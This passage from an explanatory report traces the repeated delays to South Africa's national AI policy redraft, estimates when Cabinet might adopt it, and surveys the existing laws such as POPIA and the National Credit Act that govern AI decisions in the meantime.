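MPs may pursue legislation rather than rely on a policy alone. On 17 November, Khanyisani Xulu, a researcher for the communications committee, presented a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. The proposal has five pillars and mainly aims to keep humans in command of significant decisions. iAfrica reported the meeting, and HeadTopics' *South Africa AI Policy Delayed Amidst Departmental Leadership Questions* gives more detail.

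Xulu argued that existing frameworks, including the European Union's, regulate the outputs and risk level of AI systems but do not sufficiently address how those systems reach decisions, and that South Africa could contribute something new by requiring more openness about that process. Sangoni Diko had made the same point in July, when she called for AI to become "a glass box". She also argued that governance was a strategic advantage rather than a brake on innovation, as Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*.

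The contrast with Europe is somewhat overstated, because the EU's AI Act also provides for human oversight of high-risk systems and explanations of some decisions. But Xulu identified a real difficulty. A bank can test whether its credit model rejects too many applicants from one area without learning why it rejects them, which is what a rejected applicant wants to know.

Instead of creating a new regulator, the proposal would have an AI Regulators Forum coordinate Icasa, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the National Consumer Commission and the regulators of individual sectors. A joint committee of Parliament would oversee the arrangement. Xulu and Rosman therefore largely agree on institutions, but they differ on legal force, since an Act could impose duties and penalties on companies and the redraft cannot. Sangoni Diko said in July that the policy needed to "go beyond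 principles" and that MPs wanted to see rules, which would go further than Morwane's guidelines.

MPs welcomed the paper as a starting point but raised several objections. Some feared that the regulators' jurisdictions would overlap. A forum can help regulators share information, but it can't decide which of them should act on a complaint unless the law gives it that power. Others worried that heavy regulation would discourage innovation, or doubted that anyone could realistically audit complex AI systems.

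Adrian Roos of the Democratic Alliance raised the most specific objection. He challenged a requirement for technical reproducibility, which he said no other major jurisdiction had. The rule would presumably oblige a company to show that its system gives the same result whenever it receives the same input. This is easy for a conventional credit-scoring model, which applies a fixed formula, but harder for a chatbot, which usually picks its words partly at random and whose supplier may update it without notice. A company can reduce the variation by fixing the settings and keeping the same version, but small differences between computers can still change the output.

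Roos's objection is strong against a rule that covers every AI system, but much weaker if the rule covers only systems that make significant decisions about people, where a different answer on a second attempt would itself be concerning. Reproducibility also doesn't provide the openness Xulu wants, because a system can give the same unexplained answer every time. Requiring companies to record the input, model version and result would be cheaper than requiring reproducibility, and would let an auditor reconstruct most disputed decisions.

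The law firm Michalsons says there will be no standalone AI Act, because the government prefers to use existing laws sector by sector. That is a fair reading of what the executive wants, but section 73(2) of the Constitution also allows a committee of the National Assembly to introduce a bill. Sangoni Diko's committee could therefore begin work on an Act without waiting for the redraft.

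## How the date moved to March 2027, and what follows it

The department has given several dates to MPs who would rather see the redraft before they consider a law. It gave the first on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the withdrawn draft appeared. Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general, told Parliament's communications committee to expect 60 days of public comment and a finished policy in the 2026/27 financial year (Mzekandaba, *Timeline for SA’s national AI policy revealed*, 2026). When some MPs asked for faster progress, Mashologu replied that the department might be finalising the policy by the middle of that financial year, around the end of September. Michalsons, citing the department, expects a final version by October 2026, which is probably based on the same estimate.

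| Date in 2026 | Official target | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Finished policy in 2026/27, if possible by the middle of the year | Mzekandaba |
| April | Public comment until 10 June, finished policy by 31 March 2027 | Fasken |
| 26 May | Cabinet by November, public comment in January 2027, finished policy by 31 March 2027 | Mzekandaba |
| 29 July | Cabinet in November, or January 2027 at "the latest" | TechCentral |
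| 21 September | A draft to put before Cabinet by 31 March 2027 | Schutters |
| Late October | Draft to the minister by 30 November, consultation inside government from December to February, Cabinet by March 2027, then public comment | iAfrica |

The two most recent targets came out in an interview and a conference talk. Malatsi gave the September date to a journalist, and iAfrica pointed out a few days later that the department had not announced any change. Jeanette Morwane, who manages the project, confirmed it in October at an AI discussion hosted by the Finnish embassy in Pretoria. She said her team was "working really under pressure". The headline of van Rooyen's (2026) report, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, gives the same impression.

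### From a finished policy to a draft

Malatsi gave the same target date, 31 March 2027, in May and September, but the September target was for an earlier stage of the policy. In May he told MPs that the department aimed to "finalise and have a policy outcome" by then. In September the goal was to have a draft "that we can present before Cabinet". That draft would still need public comment, revision and a second Cabinet decision before the policy was final.

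The usual description of the delay therefore understates it. iAfrica's count of at least four months, from November to March, is right for Cabinet's first decision. But the finished policy, which companies and regulators are waiting for, has moved from March 2027 to an unknown later date.

The May target was unrealistic because it did not fit the calendar the department presented at the same meeting. If the department had published the redraft on 1 January 2027, a 60-day comment period would have ended on 2 March, leaving 29 days before the end of the financial year to read the comments, revise the text and take it back to Cabinet. If it had published on 31 January, comments would have closed on 1 April, after the financial year had ended. The plan for the withdrawn draft had allowed 294 days for the same work, from 10 June 2026 to 31 March 2027.

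Mzekandaba quotes Malatsi as saying that the target depended on Cabinet's processes and on the rules for publishing draft policies. He may also have used "policy outcome" to mean something looser than adoption. Still, The Citizen and ITWeb both understood him to be promising a final policy within the year, and he had good reason to know that one month was too short. MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa’s botched AI policy announced* (2026) added to the confusion by saying that the department's "next and final draft" would come in January. That version would have been a draft for comment, with at least one more to follow.

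In May, the plan was to open public comment in January, but by July, January had become the latest month for Cabinet to decide. Morwane said she was allowing for the holidays. TechCentral described this as the timeline that Parliament had heard in May, but a January decision by Cabinet would probably have pushed public comment into February. March is only two months after her fallback date of January.

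The current wording allows a further delay. Malatsi spoke of having a draft he could present, and Morwane spoke of submitting it to Cabinet. Both could keep their word even if the document reached Cabinet on 31 March and ministers discussed it in April.

### Where the four months went

In May the department gave MPs a month-by-month plan, which The Citizen published. Comparing it with later statements by officials and the panel's chair gives a rough idea of where the work fell behind.

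| Stage | May plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Panel reviews the withdrawn draft | July | Work with the experts under way on 29 July |
| Department consolidates the advice | August | Drafting team still analysing members' notes in late October |
| Officials write the redraft | Through September | Unfinished in late October |
| Panel gives its final review | October | Panel still waiting for the final version on 25 November |
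| Cabinet approves publication | November to December | Due by March 2027 |
| Public comment opens | January 2027 | No date |

The department was roughly on schedule at the end of July. By late October its officials were still working on a task planned for August, though they may have been writing parts of the policy at the same time. Under the May plan, the complete text was due by the end of October so that it could go to Cabinet in November. The October schedule moved that deadline to 30 November, so late drafting explains about one month of the four-month delay.

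The other three months, December to February, are for consultation inside government. The May plan had no such stage and went straight from the panel's final review to Cabinet, as if other departments would either agree at once or comment during drafting.

This division slightly understates how much of the delay came from late drafting. South African offices empty out from mid-December to early January, so three months of consultation starting in December contain perhaps two months of ordinary work. A text that was ready at the end of October could have gone to other departments for the whole of November. With the holidays included, late drafting may have added closer to two months.

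The department should have foreseen the consultation stage because it had just taken another draft through it. The Daily Maverick (2025) reported in October that the policy had completed its "cluster approval process" and was waiting to go to Cabinet. Cabinet approved it for publication almost six months later, on 25 March 2026. The work had evidently not been complete in October, since according to Michalsons the draft's socio-economic impact assessment received its certificate only in early February, and the directors-general of the departments in each cluster agreed to the policy after that. Baker McKenzie called this "a critical administrative hurdle". Ministers' committees then had to consider the draft in March.

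The last part of that process alone, from the certificate to Cabinet's decision, took about seven weeks. The plan to finish the text in October and get it to Cabinet in November was therefore optimistic from the start.

Ministers had already agreed to most of the policy in March, so the department may have hoped they would approve the redraft more quickly. That would make sense if only the references had been corrected. But officials were reconsidering the seven new bodies, and moving their work to existing regulators directly affects other ministers. A minister responsible for consumer protection, for example, would want to know who will pay if the National Consumer Commission has to investigate AI products.

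Most of the slip comes from a stage that the May plan left out, and a smaller part from work that ran late. That is mildly encouraging for March, since the October schedule includes the missing stage. The drafting team also has a wider membership, which should have brought out some objections during the writing. But the department is allowing three months, with a holiday in the middle, for a process that took nearly twice as long last time. The Presidency will also be busy with a separate AI action plan that Cyril Ramaphosa wants within 90 days, as ITWeb's *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan* reported in November.

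### The deadline of 30 November

As of 4 December, nobody had said publicly whether the drafting team delivered the policy to Malatsi on time. *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026), an opinion piece from 1 December, mentioned the deadline but did not report that the draft had arrived. Three days later, Daily Maverick's *An open letter to the President* (2026) described the policy as "being redrafted for Cabinet by March 2027". That description could apply whether or not the draft had been delivered, since officials will keep changing the text during consultation. The letter was also about the President's plans rather than the department's deadline.

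There is some reason to suspect a short delay, since the panel was still waiting for the final version on Wednesday 25 November, with only three working days left. The drafters could have met the deadline by giving Malatsi the text first and letting the panel finish its opinion in December. This would be acceptable if he waited for the opinion before sending the policy to other departments. Otherwise the departments would be commenting on a text that the panel might still want to change.

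A delay of a week or two would matter little so close to the holidays. But if the text didn't reach Malatsi until late January, more than half of the consultation period would be gone, and the department would have to shorten the consultation or miss the March date.

Officials attended Parliament's communications committee on 17 November but had no mandate to brief it on the redraft's progress, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Under the May plan, the redraft should have been on its way to Cabinet that month.

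### How long the remaining stages could take

Cabinet's decision in March would only open public comment, and the department has given no date for final approval. The two completion dates below are therefore estimates, based on how long some stages took last time and the department's earlier plans for the rest.

Three intervals matter:

- **Cabinet to Gazette:** nine days, counting from Cabinet's special sitting on 1 April 2026 to publication on 10 April.
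- **Public comment:** 60 days, as the department planned for the withdrawn draft.
- **Close of comments to final approval:** between 112 and 294 days. The lower figure runs from 10 June 2026 to the end of September, when Mashologu hoped to be finalising the policy. The higher one runs to 31 March 2027, the end of the financial year in which the department had promised to finish.

The earliest finish is possible if consultation ends on time and Cabinet approves publication on Wednesday 3 March. If Cabinet decides on the last day of the financial year, the later finish applies.

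| Stage | Earliest finish (estimate) | Finish at the first plan's pace (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approves publication | 3 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Redraft appears in the Gazette | 12 March 2027 | 9 April 2027 |
| Comments close | 11 May 2027 | 8 June 2027 |
| Cabinet adopts the policy | End of August 2027 | End of March 2028 |

The estimates put the finished policy five to twelve months behind the date Malatsi gave MPs in May. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the last stage. Whether Cabinet decides in early or late March changes the result by only four weeks.

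March 2028 looks much more likely than August 2027. The earlier date requires every stage to go well and relies on a figure of 112 days from an official whom MPs were pressing to go faster. He was also talking about a draft that the public had not yet seen. The department issued its policy framework in August 2024 and was still taking the resulting draft through government in early 2026. Writing a whole policy takes longer than revising one, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests four months would be unusually quick.

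The redraft will probably attract more comments than the framework did, since the fictitious references made the policy famous. People may also ask for more time, as McCrindle did in April. A 90-day comment period would add another month to both estimates.

Industry groups and MPs have already made their main objections to the withdrawn draft, so the second round may be calmer if officials have dealt with them. A shorter policy with fewer new institutions would also give people less to dispute. These factors could bring adoption forward to late 2027, but August is still not a reliable date to plan around.

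The later stages of the original programme will also be delayed. Fasken expected sector strategies and supporting regulations to start in 2027/28, after Cabinet adopted the policy. If the department keeps that order and finishes the policy in March 2028, that work would start in 2028/29. Michalsons told clients to expect draft rules for AI with unacceptable risks by late 2026, a date that made sense only under the policy's original timetable.

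Morwane hopes to recover some of this time with the implementation road map, "so that we can immediately start implementing", iAfrica reported. The road map could shorten the gap between adoption and the first practical steps, but it will help less if public comments change the proposals it is based on. Regulators will also be reluctant to hire staff for tasks that Cabinet has not yet approved.

### Signs that each stage is complete

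Much of the process takes place in private, so outsiders may not learn of a missed internal deadline. Events in 2026 indicate what to look for.

| Stage | Due | Public sign |
|---|---|---|
| Officials give the redraft to Malatsi | 30 November 2026 | The department says so, or the panel says it has given its final opinion |
| Other departments agree to it | December to February | Officials tell MPs that the impact assessment has its certificate and that the directors-general agree |
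| Cabinet approves publication | By March 2027 | The Minister in the Presidency announces it at a briefing after a Cabinet meeting |
| Public comment opens | No date given | A notice in the Government Gazette, with the full text and a closing date |
| Officials consolidate the comments | No date given | The department publishes a summary or presents one to MPs |
| Cabinet adopts the policy | No date given | A second Cabinet announcement, with no mention of public comment, and publication of the final text |

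The department's briefing to MPs is the most useful early sign of whether Cabinet will decide in March. On 24 February 2026, a month before Cabinet approved the draft, the department told the committee about the certificate and the directors-general's agreement. If the committee has heard nothing similar by the end of February 2027, Cabinet will probably not decide in March.

A headline such as "Cabinet approves AI policy" could describe either of Cabinet's two decisions. If Cabinet has approved the policy "for public comment", the department still has to revise it and bring it back. Announcements can also get details wrong. In June, according to SAnews, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni said the department had published the withdrawn draft in March, but it appeared on 10 April. The Gazette is a better source for dates and is free to read online.

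Consolidating the comments is the hardest stage to follow from outside. Under the April notice in the Government Gazette (2026), anyone who made a written submission was taken to have agreed to its disclosure on request, unless they objected on grounds in the Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000. If the next notice has the same clause, a journalist or researcher could request the submissions and compare them with the policy that goes back to Cabinet.

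## What governs AI in South Africa while there is no policy

South Africa will probably not have an adopted AI policy until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, banks, shops and government offices that use AI must obey general laws, most of which Parliament passed long before chatbots existed. These laws usually apply the same way whether a clerk or a computer makes a decision.

### The laws that already apply

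The Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) is the closest thing South Africa has to an AI law. Under section 71, an organisation may not make a decision that has legal consequences for someone, or affects them substantially, based solely on automated profiling, such as predicting their creditworthiness, health or performance at work. The section makes exceptions for decisions connected with a contract and for those governed by a law or code of conduct that protects the person's interests. The Information Regulator enforces the Act and can impose fines of up to R10 million.

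The Consumer Protection Act of 2008 bans misleading claims about products, including claims about what an AI product can do. It also counts software as goods, so a supplier can be liable, even without negligence, if a defective program injures someone or damages property. This liability does not cover purely financial losses from following a chatbot's bad advice.

The Competition Act of 1998 prohibits rival companies from agreeing to fix prices, even if they do it through shared software. The Act is harder to apply when two retailers' pricing programs separately learn to follow each other's prices, because there may be no agreement for the Competition Commission to prosecute.

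People have stronger rights against the state. If a government decision harms someone's rights, the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000 lets them demand written reasons for it, whether or not officials used AI to make it.

Sector regulators can add their own requirements, but some are waiting too. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority is holding off on writing AI rules for a reason unrelated to the withdrawn draft. It said in September 2026 that it would wait until the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had issued global principles.

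Company boards also have King V, the corporate governance code that the Institute of Directors in South Africa published in October 2025. It recommends that boards make clear who is accountable for AI decisions and their results, and that human oversight, including the ability to override a system, match the system's risk. King V is not law, and a customer cannot sue a company for ignoring it. It matters mainly to investors, who can ask listed companies how they apply it.

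### A loan refused by an algorithm

If a bank's software automatically refuses a woman's online loan application, she can use POPIA and the National Credit Act of 2005, which governs lending.

| What she can seek | From whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant reason for the refusal, in writing | The bank, under section 62 of the National Credit Act | A reason such as "affordability" reveals little about how the software reached it |
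| Her credit record, free once a year, and correction of any errors | The credit bureau, under section 72 of the same Act | Helps only if the record is wrong |
| An explanation of the software's logic and a chance to respond | The bank, under section 71 of POPIA, with a complaint to the Information Regulator if it refuses | Applies only if the decision was fully automated |
| A ruling that the bank discriminated unfairly | An equality court, directly or through the National Credit Regulator | She sees her own refusal but not the bank's other decisions |

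The right to an explanation comes from a condition on the contract exception in section 71. The bank would say that its decision falls under this exception, and a loan application probably does. But the exception applies only if the bank met her request, which it did not, or took measures to protect her interests. Those measures must include an opportunity to make representations, and enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing for her to do so.

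The bank could avoid all this by having an employee confirm each refusal, because the decision would no longer rest "solely" on automated processing. The Act does not say how much the employee has to do, so a bank might argue that a glance at the score is enough. It also does not require a human to consider her representations, whereas European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in comparable cases.

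Discrimination is the hardest claim to prove. The National Credit Act lets lenders choose their own scoring models but forbids direct and indirect discrimination on grounds such as race. A model that uses addresses could disadvantage black applicants, because apartheid's segregation still affects where people live. An applicant could not detect this from one refusal. Somebody would have to compare thousands of decisions, which a regulator is much better placed to do.

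The withdrawn draft would have helped with some of these weaknesses. Its rules for high-risk uses would have required the bank to explain the system's outputs and allow audits, which could have uncovered a pattern of discrimination. The applicant would have received a plain-language notice without asking, and could have taken her case to an AI ombudsperson or perhaps claimed from the proposed insurance fund.

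But she could not have used any of this in December 2026. Even on the original timetable, Cabinet had until March 2027 to adopt the policy, and the bank would have had no new legal duties until Parliament or a regulator created them. The withdrawal has therefore postponed rights she might have gained later, but it has not yet deprived her of any right.

### What the delay has cost

In May, Malatsi told MPs that the department had to move quickly to avoid a prolonged "policy vacuum", as Mzekandaba reported. The most visible damage since then has been to the country's reputation. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) maps the countries with national AI strategies, which numbered more than 80 by June 2026. According to a note under the map, South Africa is not among them because of the April withdrawal.

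iAfrica's *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026) called this the clearest international cost of the failure so far. It also noted the awkward fact that Malatsi's department had contributed to the World Bank's work. So had two members of his advisory panel, Benjamin Rosman and Vukosi Marivate, who sat on the report's academic advisory committee.

The omission is embarrassing but weak evidence of practical harm. The World Bank defined a strategy as a stand-alone, government-led framework that sets out a vision and an action plan, and its note implies that a draft still out for comment would have counted. South Africa therefore lost credit for a non-binding document. Investors do not seem to have been put off either. According to the same iAfrica article, Cape Town had just approved two very large data centres, and Microsoft had committed more than R26 billion to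 data-centre capacity in South Africa.

The World Bank's report is also a useful model for the redraft. Its staff listed the AI models they used, what they used them for, and who verified the citations.

South Africa also did poorly in the Africa AI Governance Index, which the Nairobi-based Lawyers Hub published in July. It tied with Zimbabwe for eleventh on the continent, scoring 2.10 out of four, while Rwanda scored 3.25. ITWeb's *SA has Africa's deepest AI infrastructure but lags on governance*, an opinion piece by a contributor to the index, argues that the gap matters more in South Africa because its banks and retailers already use AI for credit and pricing decisions nationwide.

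That is a better argument for urgency than South Africa's ranking. The index has eight weighted pillars, and strategy is only part of what it measures, so the missing policy cannot explain the whole score. Every African sub-region also scores best on strategy and worst on implementation. Adopting a policy would probably have raised South Africa's ranking without changing how any bank tests its credit model.

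The finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, complained publicly in September that the government was holding workshops instead of delivering. *Godongwana tears into his own government's ICT policy drift* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that he cited the missing AI strategy and delays in digital migration, the switch from analogue to digital television. His criticism matters because the National Treasury would have to fund much of what the redraft proposes. But the television switch was years late before anyone wrote the AI draft, so his complaint is better evidence of a long-standing habit of delay in government than of the effects of withdrawing the AI policy.

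Another concern is that companies will take their rules from abroad. Many South African businesses buy AI tools on a foreign supplier's terms, which determine who owns the output and who pays if the tool makes a costly mistake. Companies that sell to European customers will also have to meet some requirements of the EU's AI Act, directly or because customers write them into contracts. The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027.

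Under the department's May plan, South Africa would have had a finished policy about eight months before the European duties take effect. Now those duties may well come first. Companies that have already built their systems around them will be reluctant to change them again, and may press for the local policy to match. That isn't necessarily bad, since one set of requirements is cheaper to follow than two. But European rules do not deal with South African problems such as poor AI performance in isiXhosa or Sesotho. An earlier policy would not have exempted anyone from the EU Act, but it would have given South Africa more influence over what becomes normal practice.

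### The case for waiting

In his September interview with Schutters, Malatsi argued against haste on principle, warning of the temptation to "regulate now, regulate everything". Richards (2026) told clients of the law firm ENS in *Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the withdrawal had delayed a formal framework but was not a retreat from AI governance.

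The World Bank advises governments to use their existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and human rights now, rather than wait for AI-specific ones. Senegal's data protection commission, for example, blocked the use of facial recognition to monitor employees because of privacy concerns. South Africa's Information Regulator could probably take similar action under POPIA. However, the World Bank adds that many developing countries have modern laws but lack the resources to enforce them.

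Most of the laws described above depend on somebody noticing a problem and complaining. None contains a general requirement to test an AI system before using it on the public, or to tell people they are dealing with one. The claim that little is left unregulated therefore also overlooks the difference between punishing harm and preventing it.

Without a national policy, some institutions govern their own use of AI. The South African Revenue Service (SARS) uses AI and other automation on a large scale. According to ITWeb (2026), its digital assistant handles more than three million interactions a year, and SARS sent automatic assessments to more than six million taxpayers, nearly 98% of whom accepted them. More than 120,000 people did not, so it matters how SARS deals with errors. Its commissioner, Johnstone Makhubu, says that higher-risk uses need stronger testing, human review and auditability,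 and continued monitoring for accuracy and fairness.

SARS worked this out without a national policy, but it is one of the state's more capable institutions. The lack of national guidance matters most in less capable ones, including many municipalities. Only 39 of the country's 257 municipalities received clean audits for 2024/25, as Marius Oosthuizen notes in an open letter to the President in the Daily Maverick (2026). A municipality that cannot keep its accounts in order is unlikely to design its own tests for an AI system that decides whose electricity to cut off.

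On balance, the delay has done limited damage so far. The damage will become more serious after March 2027, the original deadline, because each further month will postpone the sector strategies and binding rules that were supposed to follow adoption. The delay will be justified only if the redraft is better than the withdrawn draft.

### The President's 90-day action plan

President Cyril Ramaphosa has started a separate process that should finish sooner than the redrafted policy. On 16 November, at the start of a week-long visit to Silicon Valley, he asked his delegation to identify practical initiatives "perhaps within 90 days of our return", according to The Citizen's *'We must act fast'* (2026). In his closing address on 20 November, he made a firm commitment to a national AI action plan within 90 days, or by about 18 February 2027.

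He also intends to outline the plan's main elements in his State of the Nation Address. Presidents usually give that speech in the first half of February, so the main decisions may have to be made earlier.

A small team led by the Presidency will write the plan, with members from government departments, business and universities. ITWeb lists four priorities:

- using AI to improve public services, including health, education and agriculture;
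- attracting investment in data centres and computing, with the aim of exporting computing services;
- building South Africa's own AI capabilities and widening access to the technology;
- preparing for risks, through cybersecurity, regulatory safeguards and retraining.

The team will also draw on a ten-point plan from Andile Ngcaba, who chairs the investment firm Convergence Partners. He knows the industry well, but investors have a stake in how the government attracts investment, so the team should publish his proposals alongside its own.

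Ramaphosa announced that entrepreneurs on the trip had proposed a venture capital fund for AI start-ups, beginning with R100 million, according to The Citizen's *Ramaphosa announces R100m AI fund to back South African startups* (2026). The withdrawn draft had included an AI Innovation Fund, so at least one of its ideas may go ahead in some form before there is a policy.

It is unclear how the plan will fit with the policy. Ramaphosa said insights from the people his delegation met would help shape the National AI Policy, The Citizen reported. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, said the government would align its existing AI initiatives with partnerships from the visit rather than start again. Neither said which document would prevail if the two conflicted.

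The action plan and the policy could easily disagree. In his newsletter of 23 November, Ramaphosa called for "effective safeguards, independent evaluation and appropriate governance" for advanced AI, as well as new legal and regulatory frameworks, according to SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026). These are matters for the policy too. The hope of exporting computing services with help from foreign technology companies may also conflict with the redraft's emphasis on national control over computing and data. The department is already drafting a road map for implementing the policy, which could duplicate much of the action plan.

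The plan is due in the last two weeks of the redraft's consultation within government, shortly before the policy should go to Cabinet. If the plan contains new commitments, officials will have to add them to the policy in a hurry. The Presidency is on both teams, so it could prevent the rush by sharing its proposals with the drafters in January.

The action plan might put South Africa back on the World Bank's map, because a published government framework with a vision and a list of actions could meet the Bank's definition. The country would still have no adopted policy, and a refused loan applicant would have no new protection.

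It could do more good by setting rules for the government's own use of AI. Oosthuizen proposes adopting an interim standard for public servants before AI tools spread further through departments. The standard would cover human verification of AI output, disclosure, data protection and accountability. The communications department's internal policy on responsible AI use could serve as a starting point. Ramaphosa could introduce such a standard for national departments without a new law, and it could be in force by the time the redraft reaches Cabinet.
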